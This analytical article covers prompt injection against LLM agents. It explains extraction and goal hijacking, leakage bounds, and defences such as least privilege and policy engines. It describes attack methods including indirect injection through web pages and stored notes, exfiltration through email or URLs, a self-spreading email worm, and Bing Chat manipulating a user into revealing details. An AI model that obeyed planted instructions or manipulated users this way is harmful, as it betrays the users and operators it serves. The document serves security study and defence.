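# What Limits Prompt Extraction and Unauthorised Action in Attacks on LLM Agents

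## Two aims of prompt injection: revealing the context and triggering actions

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker writes text that, when it reaches the model, gets it to follow the attacker's instruction instead of the developer's or the user's. The name dates from 2022 and comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which the attacker types database commands into a web form meant for a name or a search term.

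An attacker may use prompt injection to obtain information or to make the model carry out a task. Prompt extraction makes the model reveal its instructions or other text it has received, such as a customer's file. Goal hijacking makes the model pursue a task the attacker chooses. An early chatbot could only write text, but an agent, which is an LLM connected to software tools, can also send messages, change files or pay bills for the attacker. The attacker can extract only information the agent holds or can fetch, and can trigger only actions that its tools and permissions allow.

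### How an agent runs

An LLM takes in text and produces a continuation. In an agent, ordinary software does everything else, running in a loop. For example, an online shop might have a support agent that can look up orders, and a customer might ask it where a parcel is.

1. The software assembles the context, meaning all the text the model receives at one moment. The context opens with the system prompt: the developer's instructions on tone, returns policy and so on, usually with a description of each tool and the arguments it accepts. After that come the customer's message, the conversation so far, and anything the software has fetched from documents or from a stored memory.
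2. The model writes either a reply to the customer or a tool call. A tool call is structured output that names a function and supplies its arguments, here an order lookup and an order number.
3. The software recognises the tool call and runs the function, using whatever credentials the shop has given the agent. The model never touches the order database itself.
4. The software adds the result, say a delivery status and an address, to the context and runs the model again.

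The loop ends when the model writes a reply with no tool call. Let *c*ₜ be the context at step *t*, *a*ₜ the model's tool call and *r*ₜ the result. Then *c*ₜ₊₁ = *c*ₜ + *a*ₜ + *r*ₜ, where the plus sign joins pieces of text end to end. Real systems trim or summarise a context that grows too long. Until they do, a sentence from one tool result stays in the model's input at every later step, so a single planted instruction can affect a series of actions.

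### Instructions and data in one stream

The people whose text ends up in a context have different levels of authority. The shop wrote the system prompt, the customer wrote the question, and a stranger may have written the product review that the software fetched to help answer it. The model receives all of this text as one sequence. Developers mark where each piece came from, and model makers train their models to give the system prompt priority over the user and the user priority over tool results. This training makes a model less likely to obey a stranger's text but does not rule it out, because the same network processes every word and nothing in it restricts the model to following instructions from only one part of the sequence.

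Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending a command and a customer's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. An LLM on its own has no such separate channel. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

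An attacker can inject malicious text directly or indirectly. In direct injection, the attacker types the text as the user of the system, and so sees the reply. In indirect injection, the attacker plants it in a page, email, file or tool result that the agent reads while working for someone else. At the shop, a customer could inject text directly through the chat window, or indirectly by saving a delivery note with an order, which the agent reads weeks later when a member of staff asks about late parcels.

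*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, divides prompt injection into goal hijacking and prompt leaking (an older name for extraction) and notes that either can come through user input or outside sources. It also distinguishes prompt injection, which disguises ordinary input as instructions from the system, from jailbreaking, which disguises a forbidden request as a harmless one.

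### Origins in 2022 and 2023

The distinction between the two aims goes back to *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), which appeared two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The paper tested attacks on GPT-3, OpenAI's main model at the time, using 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples. Each prompt was a short instruction, such as "correct this text", with a slot for the user's input, and Perez and Ribeiro put hostile text in the slot. The documentation of their test software, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *PromptInject* page, treats both attacks as a change of goal. Goal hijacking changes the goal to printing a particular string, and prompt leaking changes it to printing the application's own prompt. The tests involved no tools or outside documents, and both attacks only produced text on the attacker's own screen.

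Perez and Ribeiro reported an attack success rate (successful attacks divided by attempts) of up to 58.6% for hijacking with a hostile target phrase and up to 23.6% for leaking. Both rates varied widely with small changes. A plain request to print the prompt worked 2.9% of the time, and wrapping it in a spell-checking task raised this to 12.1% or 23.6%, depending on the wording. Hijacking with a harmless phrase succeeded 70% of the time. Hijacking succeeded in 13.8% of attempts on the smallest version of GPT-3 and 58.6% on the newest, although the rate did not rise steadily across versions.

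The gap between 58.6% and 23.6% is not evidence that hijacking is easier in general, because printing one short phrase is a much simpler task than reproducing a whole prompt, and the leaking figures cover only three wordings. All of these numbers also come from a model that has been obsolete for years. The work matters today for its vocabulary, though later researchers have broadened "goal hijacking" to cover any task the attacker chooses, not only printing a phrase.

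In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) extended both aims to applications that read outside content in *Not what you've signed up for*, which introduced the term indirect prompt injection. They built a mock chat application on GPT-4 and on an older OpenAI model. Its tools could search, read the page open in the user's browser, fetch a web address, read and send email, read an address book, and store notes between sessions. These tools returned prepared content and touched no real system. GPT-4 needed only a description of the tools in the opening prompt and direct instructions. The researchers also tested a real product, Microsoft's search chatbot Bing Chat, by hiding instructions in the invisible comments of a web page that the browser's sidebar passed to the model.

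The planted instructions steered the model in both settings, and in most cases their effect lasted for the rest of the session. Bing Chat's filter blocked prompts that a user typed but let the same prompts through when they came from a page. Some of the attacks also triggered actions. The mock email assistant read the address book and forwarded the malicious message to the user's contacts, as a computer worm would. In another test, the agent saved part of the attack in its notes, and after a reset it was compromised again as soon as a user asked it to read them.

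These demonstrations showed qualitatively that the attacks could work, but they give little idea of how often. The researchers reported that one attack, on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, lost much of its effect inside larger programs. The products have changed many times since, but the threat model, in which the attacker never talks to the agent, has lasted.

### How OWASP lists the risks

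OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main security risks of LLM applications ranks excessive agency sixth and system prompt leakage seventh. The first risk is that an application has too much power, and the second is that it reveals hidden text. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* says developers should treat the system prompt neither as a secret nor as a security control. It attributes the real danger to passwords left in the prompt and to applications that rely on the prompt to decide who may do what, rather than to the wording itself. Attackers can infer many of the rules anyway by using the system and watching how it responds.

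The current edition, published in August (OWASP, 2026), calls the category hidden context exposure. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the new name covers any context not meant for users that an attacker can read back. This includes developer instructions, policy information and tool schemas (the formal descriptions of what each tool accepts), and the category now ranks eighth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

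Excessive agency has risen to third. Infosecurity Magazine gives its three main causes as excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. For the shop, these might be a refund tool the support agent doesn't need, a refund limit far above the price of anything on sale, and payments made without human approval.

The ranking combines practitioners' judgement with incident records, so a high rank does not mean that a risk is common. Prompt injection ranks first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may well be right, but it is difficult to check, because the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare. The evidence for excessive agency looks firmer. In a September announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells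 security for agents, named it as the risk on which experts and the incident record agree most clearly.

OWASP has also kept a separate list for agents since December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, where they wrote that the project had already covered excessive agency but needed to go deeper into agents. Agent goal hijack is first on this list and tool misuse is second. Hidden context exposure, agent goal hijack and excessive agency are different kinds of thing. The first is a loss of information, the second is an attack, and the third is a flaw in the system's setup that exists before any attack.

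Sotiropoulos and colleagues use EchoLeak, in which hidden text turned an office assistant into a means of stealing data, as their example of agent goal hijack. Slides by Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, count data theft among the outcomes of a hijacked goal, though in the vocabulary of 2022 EchoLeak sounds like a leak rather than a hijacking. Counting data theft this way makes sense because of who receives the model's output.

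### Who sees the output

A direct attacker reads the model's replies, so if the model prints its system prompt in the chat window, the attack has succeeded without using any tools.

An indirect attacker usually can't see the agent's reply, which goes to the user who asked for help. Even if planted text makes the model print its entire context, the attacker doesn't see it. The attacker must also exfiltrate the private information, which means moving it to a place where they can read it. In an agent, this commonly takes an unauthorised tool call. The attacker then hijacks the agent to extract information, which is why EchoLeak fits under OWASP's heading.

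The most obvious way for an attacker to get information out of the system is through a tool that can send it, such as email. The US standards agency NIST describes a test by CAISI, its centre for AI standards, in which injected text told an agent to send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. CAISI tried injected tasks in three new risk areas and frequently got the agent to comply in all of them.

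A read tool is meant to bring information into the context, but it can also send information out. When an agent fetches a web page, its request goes to the server that hosts the page. If the model has put a customer's name into the web address, the server's owner can find the name in the log. Greshake and colleagues pointed this out in 2023 for both search queries and fetched addresses. They also found that data can leak without a tool, because the user can pass on the data. In one test conversation, Bing Chat got a researcher who was playing a journalist to reveal a name and a profession, then pressed the researcher to follow a link and enter a code based on the name. The injected text had set only the aim of persuading the user discreetly, and the model produced the tactics.

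An indirect attacker usually can't see the agent's answers, but can read them if the agent posts them in public, for instance as comments on an open-source software project.

An unauthorised action can succeed even if the attacker never sees the agent's output. The agent can send a refund to the attacker's account or delete a file without the attacker reading its confirmation. However, an indirect attacker lacks feedback. An attacker in the chat window can see a refusal, reword the request and try again, but one who planted a sentence in a delivery note may never learn whether the agent read it.

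### A support agent that gains tools

Suppose the shop builds its support agent in stages. At first the agent only answers questions, and its context contains only the system prompt and the conversation. The shop then adds a tool that reads customer records, later one that sends email, and finally one that issues refunds. *OWASP Top 10 LLM Risks Explained*, from the security company Outpost24, describes a similar support assistant with access to customer records and billing, which an attacker could trick into paying refunds or exposing those records.

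As long as the agent only answers questions, attackers can only use direct injection, because only the shop and the customer put text into the context. The record-reading tool makes indirect injection possible, because customers write parts of their own records and the agent may read those parts later while helping someone else.

| The agent can | What prompt extraction could gain | What goal hijacking could gain |
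|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | A customer in the chat could read the shop's instructions, along with any password a developer left in them. | The same customer could make the agent write an insult or promise a false discount, but only in that customer's own chat. |
| Also read customer records | The customer could read other people's addresses and orders, if the lookup tool returns them. | Text planted in a record could cause needless lookups or wrong answers to staff, though it could not alter a record. |
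| Also send email | Planted text could have the agent mail customers' details to an outsider who never opens the chat. | An attacker could send fraudulent messages to customers from the shop's own address. |
| Also issue refunds | An attacker would learn little more than the refund tool's description and any approval rules in it. | An attacker could have the agent pay out money, up to whatever limit the payment software enforces. |

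The email tool makes leaks much more dangerous, even though it gives the agent almost no new information, because an outsider can now collect what the lookup tool could already read. Nearly all of the risk added by the refund tool comes from the refunds an attacker could trigger.

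## How much an attacker can learn: limits from information theory

Information theory can measure in bits both how much information an agent holds or can fetch and how much one reply can carry. Together these amounts give a minimum number of replies an attacker needs to recover a secret.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures the uncertainty about something before anyone looks. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, which a single yes-or-no answer settles. A secret *S* that is equally likely to take any of *K* values has an entropy of *H*(*S*) = log₂ *K*, roughly the number of optimally chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify it. Suppose the shop has put a random four-digit discount code in its support agent's system prompt. There are 10,000 possible codes, so the code's entropy is about 13.3 bits.

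When some values are more likely than others, the formula becomes *H*(*S*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) is the probability of each value, and the entropy is lower than if all values were equally likely. If the shop used 1234 half the time and otherwise picked evenly from the other codes, the entropy would fall to about 7.6 bits. Entropy therefore depends on what the attacker already knows. A 2,000-character system prompt has far less entropy than 2,000 random characters, because an outsider could guess much of its wording.

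Mutual information is the amount by which an observation *O* reduces that uncertainty:

*I*(*S*; *O*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *O*)

The last term is the average uncertainty that remains after the attacker sees *O*. If the agent truthfully reveals whether the code's first digit is even, the attacker gains one bit and 12.3 remain. If the agent gives the same refusal whatever the code is, the attacker gains nothing. A reply can carry information without containing any part of the secret, provided that replies vary with the secret. The leakage per query, *L*, is the mutual information between the secret and what the attacker observes from one reply.

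### The ceiling and the speed limit

The attacker's remaining uncertainty about *S* can't fall below zero, so they can never gain more than *H*(*S*) bits about it, however many replies they collect. Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025) state this limit in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, a study of office assistants that answer questions from a company's private files. If *S* is the entire context, the replies can't reveal more information about it than it contains.

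The same reasoning applies to a secret that never enters the context. If the shop keeps its bank password in a system the agent can't read, the context contains no information about the password. The agent's replies depend on the password only through the context, so they can't reveal anything about it either. A model may also leak text it memorised during training, but that can't include a password the shop chose afterwards.

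The speed limit comes from adding up the gains. The total information in a conversation is the sum of what each reply adds to the replies before it. If no reply can add more than *L* bits, whatever the attacker has already learned, then *T* replies give at most *T* × *L* bits. To remove all the uncertainty, the attacker needs

*T* ≥ *H*(*S*) / *L*

Balashov and colleagues use the example of a nine-digit project code, which holds about 30 bits. An attacker who gets truthful yes-or-no answers can halve the remaining range with each question and finish after 30. In their simulations, attackers recovered an *n*-bit secret with about *n* such questions in more than 99% of cases. This result matches the arithmetic but gives little evidence of how readily a deployed assistant would answer the questions.

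Most replies are also much longer than a yes or a no. In another of the simulations, an attacker reconstructed a 500-word report with 90% accuracy in 20 turns, which is more than 100 bits a turn even at a modest five bits per word. The speed limit therefore depends on how much information one reply can contain, which is a lot for an agent that writes paragraphs. Refusals can also reveal whether a file exists, if the assistant refuses in one way when it does and in another when it doesn't.

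### Allowing the attacker some error

The bound *H*(*S*)/*L* applies to an attacker who ends up certain, but many attackers would settle for being right 99% of the time. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) set out to calculate the fewest queries that could achieve a chosen error rate, ε. They write *T* for the hidden property the attacker wants and *Z* for everything the attacker observes from one query. *Z* may be only the text of the reply, or may include the model's written reasoning or the probabilities it assigned to each word. The leakage per query is *I*(*Z*; *T*), or *I* for short.

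Their bound for a hidden string rests on Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects uncertainty with mistakes: someone who is still missing much of the information must often guess wrong. If the string is equally likely to be any of *K* possibilities, the chance of error after *N* replies is at least

1 − (information gained + 1) / log₂ *K*

The denominator is the uncertainty at the start. Someone who has learned half the bits of a long string will therefore name the wrong string at least about half the time. The extra 1 is a small allowance that keeps the formula simple. Since *N* replies provide at most *N* × *I* bits, requiring an error of no more than ε and rearranging gives

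*N* ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*

In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Kaneko and Baldwin say that this step assumes the replies are independent draws from one distribution once the secret is fixed. This assumption fits someone who repeats the same question, but a real attacker changes the question after each reply. The bound still holds for a real attacker if *I* is the most information that any reply could add at any point in the conversation.

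A random key of 16 characters, each a digit or an upper- or lower-case letter, has 62 options per character and so holds 16 × log₂ 62, or about 95.3 bits. At 1% error the numerator is 0.99 × 95.3 − 1 = 93.3, so an attacker who gets one bit per reply needs at least 94 queries. Recovering the key without error from yes-or-no answers takes at least 96 queries, because 95 answers can distinguish only 2⁹⁵ keys, or 83% of the possible ones. If the attacker can instead get the model to repeat the same key in full, one reply carries all 95.3 bits and a single query is enough.

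### Where the simplified formula fails

Kaneko and Baldwin go on to simplify the bound to

*N* ≥ log₂(1/ε) / *I*

They state this version in the abstract, test it in the experiments, and present it as a minimum for any kind of target, but it does not hold for every kind of target. If the secret is a single bit, such as whether the shop has a hidden discount, and the agent answers the question truthfully, one one-bit reply reveals the secret. At 1% error, however, the formula gives log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6, which implies that the attacker needs seven queries.

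The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Fano's inequality shows that the information gained must be at least the starting uncertainty minus a term that depends on the error. Kaneko and Baldwin show that this term is smaller than log₂(1/ε), then wrongly conclude that the information gained must be larger than log₂(1/ε). For a one-bit secret at 1% error, the inequality requires only about 0.92 bits, which one clear answer provides.

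For long strings, the simplified formula is correct but gives a weak bound. For the 16-character key, it gives a minimum of seven one-bit replies, while the entropy form gives 94. The simplified minimum would still be seven for a key ten times as long, because the formula does not include the secret's length.

The expression log₂(1/ε)/*I* can properly be used to estimate how many unreliable hints will settle a yes-or-no question. Each additional independent hint multiplies the chance of error by a roughly constant factor, so cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% takes about twice as many hints. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* that this many observations are enough for someone who weighs them optimally. Their result uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which equals the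 mutual information when both answers are equally likely at the start. The attacker may succeed with fewer observations, so this number is not a minimum.

If the agent's answer to a yes-or-no question is right only 60% of the time, each answer carries 0.029 bits. The formula gives 229 answers for 1% error, but a majority vote over roughly 130 independent answers is enough, so the formula is too high by less than a factor of two here. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) agrees with this result. It shows that, for two equally likely options, the number of samples needed grows with log(1/ε), up to a constant factor, as long as each sample is only weakly informative. When the tolerated error is only moderately better than a blind guess, the paper loosely describes the minimum number of samples as the starting uncertainty divided by the information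 per sample, which is the *H*(*S*)/*L* rule.

The entropy form is therefore the right one for prompt extraction. The simplified form greatly underestimates how well short replies protect a long random key, and it overestimates how well they protect a yes-or-no fact.

### What Kaneko and Baldwin measured

The experiments covered seven models: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, three models from the OLMo 2 family and two from Llama 4. The three kinds of attack were system prompt extraction, jailbreaking, and the recovery of articles that researchers had trained a model to forget. Kaneko and Baldwin list GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 only for the jailbreaks, so the evidence on system prompts comes from the OLMo and Llama models.

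The experiments varied what the attacker could see. In the most restricted setting, the attacker saw only the text of the reply. The other settings added the model's written reasoning, the word probabilities (logits), or both. An extraction counted as successful if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how much of two texts matches in the same order. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries. Some attacks were adaptive, revising each query in light of earlier replies, while others only paraphrased a starting request until one version worked.

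Across the three kinds of attack, adaptive attackers who saw only the reply needed about a thousand queries. Those who saw word probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw the full reasoning needed a few dozen. If the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the leakage per query, a drop from 1,000 to 30 means each query leaked about 33 times as much.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested for that inverse relation by plotting the number of queries against estimated leakage, both on logarithmic scales. An exact inverse relation would appear as a straight line with a slope of −1. Across the seven models, the slopes ranged from −1.03 to −0.97 for adaptive attacks and from −0.32 to 0.26 for paraphrasing attacks, which don't use the leaked information, so extra leakage did little to reduce the number of queries they needed.

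These slopes are close to −1, but they don't confirm the theorem, which concerns information about a hidden property. For extraction, that property would be the system prompt itself. The experiment instead estimated information about a success flag, which records whether the attack worked. A flag with two values holds at most one bit, while a system prompt may hold thousands, so the estimates can't be used as *I* in the formula for a hidden string. The slope also can't be used to distinguish the two formulas, because both have *I* in the denominator and differ only in the numerator.

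Low success rates alone could also produce some of the inverse relation. If an attack rarely succeeds, its success flag is nearly always "no" and carries little information, and the attack also needs many queries. The flat slopes for paraphrasing suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The experiment does support the practical finding that exposing reasoning or word probabilities made adaptive attacks much faster on these models.

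### What raises the ceiling

The limit on what an attacker can learn depends on everything the agent can be made to read, which may be far more than the context holds when the conversation starts. In the office assistants that Balashov and colleagues describe, the user's question influences which company files enter the context. For an agent with read tools, the limit is the entropy of all the data its tools can return to that user.

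Giving an agent a lookup tool can greatly increase how much it could leak. The shop's agent began with a 13-bit discount code. Suppose the shop now gives it a tool that can look up any of 100,000 customers, each with a phone number containing nine unpredictable digits. The phone numbers alone hold about three million bits. Extracting any single number still takes at least 30 yes-or-no answers or one plain reply, but an attacker who finishes with one customer can start on the next. If the lookup software returns only the record of the customer who has logged in, the other customers' numbers never reach the context, and the limit on what the agent can leak about them is again zero bits, whatever the model does.

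Memory raises the limit on how much an attacker can learn over time. If a customer types a card number in March, an agent that saves notes between sessions may still have it in June. The attacker doesn't need to be present when the customer types it, and can spread the queries over weeks.

Longer contexts can hold more secrets, and surrounding a secret with other text doesn't reliably protect it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, placed a random nine-digit number in a personal assistant's memory file, along with up to 256,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) of invented journal entries, health notes and financial records. At every context size, they recovered the whole number at least once from each of the two models they tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. More text made recovery less frequent on Claude but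 more frequent on Gemini.

### Narrowing the channel

A developer can also reduce what each reply reveals. A filter that works only on the model's output can't add information about the secret, so hiding word probabilities or reasoning from the user may reduce leakage and can't increase it. Limiting the agent to fixed replies reduces leakage much further. If the shop's agent can answer only with one of four delivery statuses, each answer carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the 16-character key takes at least 47 queries at 1% error. This cap holds even if an attacker controls the model completely, provided that ordinary software enforces the four options and the attacker sees nothing else, such as how long each answer took.

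Withholding replies at random works in a similar way. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposes information censorship, a limit on the expected leakage over a set number of interactions, and describes a mechanism that meets the limit by sometimes returning an empty reply. If the software blanks half of all replies at random, the average leakage per query halves and the attacker needs about twice as many queries. Honest customers also get half as many answers, which is a serious drawback for a support agent.

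Making the model's wording less random is a less certain defence. Kaneko and Baldwin found that it reduced leakage, but Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *SPORE*, found that their attack on agents' memory worked about as well when randomness was low.

Telling a model to keep a secret doesn't limit how much information its output can leak. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared. A second copy of the model then read two stories written under different secret words and had to pick the one that matched a given word. It was right up to 79% of the time, against 50% by chance, because a model given the word "lighthouse" tended to write about spiral staircases and great lenses.

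When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid every association with the word, most of the guessers did worse than chance, because the models now steered their stories away from the secret. This still leaks information, since anyone who notices the pattern can reverse the guess. For GPT-5.4, the guesser was right only 8.8% of the time, which corresponds to at least 0.57 bits about which story had which secret. By this measure, GPT-5.4 leaked more under the firmer instruction than any model did under the milder one, where the leakiest model's 79% result corresponds to at least 0.26 bits.

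Short jokes leaked nothing detectable. Several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was, and a reply that never changes carries zero bits of information about the secret. The four delivery statuses limit leakage by the same principle, but the software guarantees that limit, whereas the limit for jokes depends on how the models happen to behave.

Fairoze and colleagues measured a similar leak directly in bits. They told eight models to protect a random number, made harmless requests, and trained a small model to infer the number from the replies. An attacker starts with 6.64 bits of uncertainty about a two-digit number. After the best attack, 2.06 bits remained for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.54 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although all eight models had refused every direct request. GPT-5.4 nano leaked almost nothing, with 6.62 bits remaining.

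The researchers' explanation is that a model told to protect a number avoids writing it, so the number's absence becomes a clue. On Claude Opus 4.6, more emphatic instructions made the number easier to recover, though Gemini leaked heavily under every wording. The attack works only if the attacker knows how long the secret is and the instructions name the particular value to protect. The study used random digits, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on secrets in ordinary prose. Even so, it is good evidence that counting refusals can miss most of a leak.

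If *L* can't be reduced to zero, limiting the number of queries still caps the total leakage. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from Kaneko and Baldwin's university, suggests treating the product of queries and bits per query as a budget. It also warns that the leakage estimates are approximate and that response times and caching can leak information that an analysis of the text misses.

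At the shop, 20 replies of two bits each would give an attacker at most 40 bits. That is more than enough to identify a nine-digit phone number, but it would leave about 43 quadrillion possibilities for the 16-character key. The limit also has to apply to each attacker, not just each account, because someone with ten accounts could collect up to 400 bits about a secret that all ten conversations share.

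Each of these caps applies only to the channel it covers. If an indirect attacker receives nothing from the agent, the leakage per query is zero, however many messages the attacker plants. But suppose the agent then gains a tool that can request any web address. A single 2,000-character address, with 64 possible symbols per character, can carry 12,000 bits, or about 125 of the 16-character keys, even if the chat window shows only a delivery status.

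## How much an attacker can do: limits set by tools and permissions

Suppose the shop's support agent decides refund requests, and ordinary software accepts only "approve" or "decline" from it. An attacker who controls the agent completely can send one bit through each decision. Leaking the 16-character key would take 96 decisions, but approving a payment takes only one, whether it is for $5 or $50,000. Limiting the bits an agent can send therefore doesn't limit the harm an action can do. That harm depends on the agent's reach, meaning the actions and data that its tools and permissions make available to whoever controls it.

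Information theory can measure an attacker's influence, but not the value of what the influence changes. *Quantification of Integrity* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) defines contamination as the information about untrusted inputs that someone could learn from a program's trusted outputs, given its trusted inputs. The formula is the same as for leakage from secret inputs to public outputs, with untrusted inputs replacing secret ones and trusted outputs replacing public ones. For example, if a program flips a trusted bit whenever an untrusted bit is 1, and both bits are random, the contamination is one bit.

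The refund decision can also carry at most one bit of contamination, however large the refund. If every planted message asks for approval and the agent always complies, the shop pays every time, but the measured contamination is zero because the decision never varies.

With *b* bits, an attacker can choose between at most 2ᵇ outcomes. A menu of four delivery statuses and a menu of four refunds ($0, $10, $50 and $10,000) both carry two bits, but the refund menu can cost the shop $10,000 each time. If *h*(*a*) is the harm done by action *a*, the harm from one hijacked action is at most the largest *h*(*a*) among the actions the agent can take.

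### What makes up an agent's reach

An agent without a refund tool can't issue a refund, even if an attacker fully controls the model. If the agent has one, the possible damage depends largely on which arguments the tool accepts. An attacker can empty the shop's balance through a tool that accepts any account and any amount, but a tool that takes only an order number and refunds the original card is of little use to an outsider.

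Each tool also runs with someone's credentials. An order lookup tool that uses the logged-in customer's account returns only that customer's orders, while one that uses a staff account returns everybody's. According to a Google paper on agent security, injected text can get an agent to carry out an attacker's commands with the user's authority. Simon Willison quotes the paper in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (Willison, 2025).

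An attacker can also do more when an agent takes more steps without review. The Google paper warns that each planning cycle gives malicious data another chance to take over. It describes a policy engine, which is ordinary software that intercepts each tool call. The engine might block purchases over $500 and ask the user to confirm those between $100 and $500. Under that rule alone, a hijacked agent could make 50 purchases of just under $100 each, spending nearly $5,000 without triggering a confirmation request. A limit on total spending would prevent this, and the engine in the paper can take earlier actions into account.

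When an agent asks for approval at every step, users start clicking "yes" to everything, a problem Willison calls prompt fatigue. Some products now ask less often. Willison notes in his posts tagged "lethal-trifecta" that Anthropic has made auto mode the default for its coding agent, Claude Code, on several subscription plans. In this mode, Claude Code runs steps without asking the user to approve each one.

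Finally, some effects are easier to undo than others. The shop can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't recall an email that a customer has already read. The Google paper proposes requiring explicit human confirmation before critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting large amounts of data, authorising large payments or changing security settings.

### Confidentiality, integrity and the confused deputy

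Prompt extraction breaches confidentiality, the long-established security principle that information should reach only people entitled to it. Goal hijacking breaches integrity, an equally established principle that only authorised people should be able to change data or direct what a system does. An attacker who plants text that makes the shop's agent email out customer records breaches both, because the agent follows an unauthorised instruction and discloses private data.

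Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, distinguished unauthorised release of information from unauthorised modification, and noted that an intruder can modify information without seeing it. An attacker can therefore obtain a refund without seeing the agent's reply.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a program can misuse valid permissions on someone else's behalf. The program was a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. That directory also held the billing records. The compiler also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. When a user named the billing file, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to it and let the compiler overwrite the records.

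According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not specify which one to use. Checking for the billing file's name would not have protected other sensitive files. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

Hardy's solution is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and grants access to it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, but did not have one.

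Like the compiler, the shop's agent uses its own access to carry out other people's requests, but it can also mistake a stranger's text for a request. Capabilities help with access. If the software gives the agent a reference to the logged-in customer's order, instead of a tool that accepts any order number, an attacker can't make the agent open someone else's. But an attacker could still get the agent to refund that order after the parcel has arrived, because the agent needs the refund capability for legitimate refunds. Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* formally defines freedom from confused deputy attacks and relates it to the flow of untrusted information into trusted results, which Clarkson and Schneider measure.

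Saltzer and Schroeder also propose the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. The main reason they give is that this limits the damage from an accident or error, on a page reproduced in *Principles*, a set of lecture slides by Levchenko (2017). Least privilege reduces what the shop loses when a model follows planted text, but it doesn't make the model less likely to follow it.

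Two other principles on the same page also apply to agents. Separation of privilege requires two keys to open one lock, so that no single deception is enough to open it. At the shop, a large refund might need approval from both the agent and a member of staff. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access, so it needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. The refund software can verify that the call came from the agent, but not whose words led the agent to make it.

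### When an action counts as a breach

Permissions alone don't distinguish an attack from ordinary work. The shop's agent might issue the same $40 refund in response to a manager's request or a planted note. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines security as a relation between an action and its execution context. That context includes the user's request, the actions and results so far, the agent's memory and the state of outside systems. It also includes a list of authenticated sources and a graph of permissions showing which sources may access or influence which others.

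They require four properties at every step.

| Property | What it requires | A breach at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The user's objective is allowed, and the agent's actions as a whole stay on it. | A customer asks about a parcel, and the agent starts ordering new stock. |
| Action alignment | Each individual action serves the objective. | While tracing the parcel, the agent opens the customer's payment history. |
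| Source authorisation | The instructions the agent follows come from authenticated sources. | A stranger's product review makes the agent issue a refund. |
| Data isolation | Information goes only where the permission graph allows. | The agent gives one customer another customer's address. |

Under these definitions, an indirect injection breaches both source authorisation and action alignment. In the paper's example, a recipe on a website tells a cooking agent to bake at 350°F. The website isn't an authenticated source, but the instruction serves the task, so the agent can legitimately follow it. An instruction on the same page to email out the user's data would be an attack, because it doesn't serve the task.

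In a direct injection, an authenticated user asks for something that conflicts with the developer's instructions, which breaches task alignment. Siu and colleagues classify requests to print the system prompt as direct injections. In a confused deputy attack, the agent uses its own permission to reach a resource for a user who has no permission to reach it.

The framework describes the role of context well, but its combined formula contains a redundancy. Write *T* for task alignment, *A* for action alignment, *S* for "all the instructions came from authenticated sources" and *D* for data isolation. The formula is then

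secure = *T* and *A* and (*S* or *A*) and *D*

The "or *A*" is there to permit cases like the recipe. But the formula already requires *A*, and "*S* or *A*" is true whenever *A* is, so the source check never changes the result. Siu and colleagues nevertheless describe each of the four properties as necessary.

In one of their own examples, a recipe page tells the agent which of the user's payment cards to use when it orders the ingredients. They call this a breach because only the user should choose the card. They also say that paying with that card serves the shopping task, so the formula would count the action as secure if nothing else were wrong. A rule that fits the example would need to check who chose each sensitive argument as well as whether the action serves the task.

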